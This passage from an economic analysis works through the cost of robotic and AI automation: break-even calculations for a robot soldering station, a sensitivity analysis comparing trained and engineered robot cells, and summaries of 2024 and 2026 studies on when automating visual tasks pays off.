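| Google picking robots | 580,000 real grasps | About $17,000 | 800 robot hours; staff hours unknown | 96% on new objects | Handled new objects without retraining | Seven arms |
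| Amazon stowing robots | Production records and labelled images | Unknown | Unknown | 85.9% of attempts | New data needed when the motions change | Number of robots unknown |
| Yokkaichi column | Simulated column | Unknown | 18-month project | Over four years without reported model problems | Unclear | One column in continuous use |
| π∗0.6 folding boxes | Demonstrations and real practice | $800 for practice; pretraining unknown | Up to 320 hours of practice | About 90% | More practice for each task | All customers share the pretraining |

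The reliability figures are not directly comparable, because some are per attempt and others are per game or finished product. The only computing bills above $20,000 were for game programs and the Rubik's Cube hand. The computing cost is unknown for the three systems that worked on real production lines or in a chemical plant, but those projects took four to 18 months. At $150 an hour, even one engineer would have cost $100,000 or more.

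### How many motors pay for the motor line

Before automation, one operator spent 319 seconds on each motor at this stage. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* divides this into 72.6 seconds for dipping the circuit board, 162.8 for soldering and 83.6 for quality checks. The operator can now do the dipping and the checks while the robot solders, which saves 143 to 159 seconds per motor.

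The paper gives no wages or project cost. At the $25 an hour assumed earlier for a worker, the saving is worth $0.99 to $1.10 per motor. If development cost $300,000, the price of one engineer for a year, the station would have to solder about 270,000 to 300,000 motors to recover it. At $20 an hour, it would have to solder 340,000 to 380,000. With three engineers, the development cost and the number of motors needed to recover it would triple.

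Running one shift a day for 250 days a year, at 167 motors per shift, the station would solder about 42,000 motors a year. It would take about seven years to pay for its development, and longer to pay for the hardware as well. The next table assumes a saving of $1.05 per motor and a cost of $100,000 per station for the arms, soldering equipment, cameras and installation.

| Stations sharing the development | Cost per station | Motors per station to break even | Years on one shift |
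|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | 381,000 | 9.1 |
| 3 | $200,000 | 191,000 | 4.6 |
| 10 | $130,000 | 124,000 | 3.0 |

Even if hundreds of stations shared the development cost, each would still need 2.3 years of single shifts to pay for its own hardware. That is longer than the two years British buyers typically accept. A second shift would halve the time if the factory could sell the extra motors and had someone to load the parts.

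The saving also depends on what the operator does with the freed time. Dipping and checking still take 156 seconds per motor, so the operator is busy for nearly all of the robot's cycle. The factory gains only if it either sends more motors through the stage or runs the stage for fewer hours and gives the operator other work. Since the whole line's output rises by only about 5%, most of the gain has to come from the operator's other work.

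Failures hardly affect this calculation. The two faulty motors took about 47 seconds each to repair, which adds less than a cent to the average cost of a motor. If each failure had cost $5, failures would have added an average of 9 cents per motor, and the station would have needed about a tenth more motors to break even.

A change of product could matter more. If a new type of motor took an engineer a week of demonstrations, new waypoints and testing, that week would cost $6,000. The station would have to solder about 5,700 motors of that type to recover the money, which would take seven weeks of single shifts. For smaller orders, having a person do the soldering would be cheaper.

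### What happens to the $12 an hour

Voigt and Haddadin's figure of $12 for an hour's worth of human work assumes a $60,000 system that lasts 20,000 hours. If a worker costs $25 an hour, a robot working at a quarter of human speed replaces $6.25 of labour an hour. It would therefore recover its price after 9,600 hours, which takes 13 months if it runs around the clock, or almost five years if it runs a single shift a day.

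The $12 is sensitive to several costs that the calculation leaves out:

| Change to the calculation | Cost of one hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $12 |
| The product ends after three years of single shifts, and the firm reuses the arm | $21 |
| A worker spends six minutes of every robot hour helping | $22 |
| The complete cell costs four times the $40,000 for the arm and basic equipment | $32 |
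| The product ends after three years of single shifts, and the firm scraps the cell | $40 |
| The complete cell costs four times the full $60,000 | $48 |

Wages in the study's high-wage countries work out to roughly $31 to $60 an hour, so the robot at $48 an hour would still be cheaper than a worker in some of them, but not all.

Multiplying the full $60,000 by four probably overstates the cost, because the rule of thumb for integration applies to the price of the bare robot, and the $60,000 already includes $20,000 for setup. Voigt and Haddadin could also argue that their method needs little special equipment, since the four industrial jobs needed no custom grippers and at most two days of setup.

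That is a good reason to leave out a custom gripper and months of commissioning. But a production cell would still need a supply of precisely placed parts, safety equipment and a connection to the line. At the consultancy prices given earlier, these would add $29,000 to $125,000, raising the $12 to between $18 and $37. This range is more realistic than $12 or $48, although the $40,000 may already cover some of the equipment.

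Working one shift a day does not change the $12 if the robot still reaches 20,000 hours, but that takes three times as long, or almost seven years of daily work. The product may be discontinued before then. In the table, three years of single shifts add up to only 6,000 hours, so the cost per hour is higher. Reusing the arm avoids much of the loss.

Human help is expensive because the robot is slow. Six minutes of help per robot hour costs $2.50, but the robot needs four hours to do what a person does in one, so the help adds $10 to the cost of that work. At about eight minutes per robot hour, the total reaches $25, the worker's hourly wage, and the robot no longer saves money. A policy that often gets stuck could easily need that much help.

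### Which input matters most

The earlier comparison between a trained cell and an engineered one makes it possible to change one input at a time. The trained cell costs $50,000 more at the start, and here that whole amount counts as engineering. A changeover costs $15,000 for the engineered cell and $3,000 for the trained one, of which $2,900 is engineering and $100 is computing, enough for 50 hours on an H100. The trained cell's advantage after N changeovers is

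N × ($15,000 − engineering − computing − $5 × extra failure rate × units) − $50,000

With ten changeovers, 100,000 units after each and 1% more failures, the trained cell comes out $20,000 ahead. The table shows the result after halving or doubling each input.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Computing price | $20,500 ahead | $19,000 ahead |
| Engineering time, including the first $50,000 | $59,500 ahead | $59,000 behind |
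| Extra failure rate | $45,000 ahead | $30,000 behind |
| Units per changeover | $45,000 ahead | $30,000 behind |
| Number of changeovers | $15,000 behind | $90,000 ahead |

Engineering time has the largest effect on the trained cell's advantage, followed by the number of changeovers. The cost of computing has almost no effect. It would have to rise from $100 to $2,100 per changeover to cancel the advantage. At $800 per changeover, the estimated cost of GPU time for π∗0.6's practice on boxes, the trained cell would still be $13,000 ahead.

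In practice, the failure rate may matter most, because it varies by far more than a factor of two. If both cells failed equally often, the trained cell would be $70,000 ahead. At AutoMate's real-world failure rate of 13.5%, it would be $605,000 behind an engineered cell that never failed. The cost of each failure matters just as much. If a worker could fix each one in 47 seconds, as on the motor line, the trained cell would still be about $67,000 ahead with 1% more failures.

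A high production volume favours training over manual work, but it favours a more reliable engineered machine over training. On the motor line, every additional motor saves a little labour, which helps repay the development cost. In the comparison above, every additional unit is another chance for the trained cell to fail where the engineered cell would have succeeded.

### An earlier test of the same question

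In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a custom computer-vision system costs less than paying workers to do the same visual task. They examined 420 tasks in the US economy, such as checking products for defects. Like the calculations above, their model compares a large initial cost with a small saving on each piece of work.

Engineering is the largest cost, at $1,765,000 for a six-month project and $242,840 a year for maintenance. The model also includes the cost of training images, which rises steeply with the accuracy required. Computing adds the cost of training, plus at most about 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced. The model spreads these costs over five years and discounts later costs and savings at a rate of 5%.

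Engineering and maintenance alone come to about $2.9 million over the five years. A firm would have to spend about $630,000 a year on labour for that one task to justify this cost. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year, so about 45 such bakeries would have to share the system.

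The model's main result was that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of visual tasks, measured by the pay that goes to them. If one system could serve the whole economy, the share would rise to 88%, and sharing systems within each industry would be enough for most of that increase. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such sharing would spread quickly, because a supplier would have to persuade many firms to buy the same system and share their data, and one firm's system might not work for another. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and no outside supplier was likely to have the images needed to train a system for that.

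They also varied one input at a time. Engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more than the price of cloud computing, and no single change raised the 23% above 33%. A much cheaper version, with free data and computing, a $165,000 project and $122,840 a year for maintenance, raised it to 49%. Their results are consistent with the calculation above, in which cheap computing makes little difference while engineering remains expensive.

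#### The 2026 update

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, an update from an overlapping team, let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. To estimate the cost of accuracy, they trained an image-recognition network in 80 different set-ups and fitted the formula

error = eᵏ × (α/Dᵃ + β/Tᵇ + σ/Mᶜ + G)

where D is the number of training images, T the number of training steps and M the size of the network. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Each increase in D, T or M reduces the error by less than the one before.

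For a choice between two answers, such as "good" or "defective", a small system could replace 80% of the human work. Raising that share to 91% took four times the images, five times the training steps and a network twenty times as large. Stopping before full automation and letting people handle the remaining cases is therefore often cheapest. The motor line similarly divides its work between a robot and a person.

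The update found that, for single firms, the visual tasks worth automating made up only 10.8% of the pay for all visual tasks, with 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. The share rose to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group used the same system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy did. The two models calculate accuracy and labour savings differently, so the fall from 23% to 10.8% does not mean that automation became less attractive. In both models, the share is much larger when firms share a system.

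The absolute percentages are somewhat dated. Li and colleagues took their engineering, data and computing costs from the 2024 study, which based its engineering costs on a project described in 2021. AI coding agents can now do some of the engineering, as they did for Jang's Go program, so the cheaper version of the 2024 model may be closer to current costs. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the 2024 model by some of its developers, predicted a first wave of automation in tasks where it already paid, then a slower phase that would depend on new business models or large cost reductions. Cheaper engineering would start that second phase sooner.

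Robots benefit less than vision software from sharing development across sites. A supplier can copy software to another customer for very little, but every new motor station needs its own arms and soldering equipment. With the costs assumed above, sharing could reduce the price of a station from $400,000 to $100,000 at best. Once enough sites share the development, cheaper hardware and installation would therefore matter more than cheaper training for a robot that does only one job.
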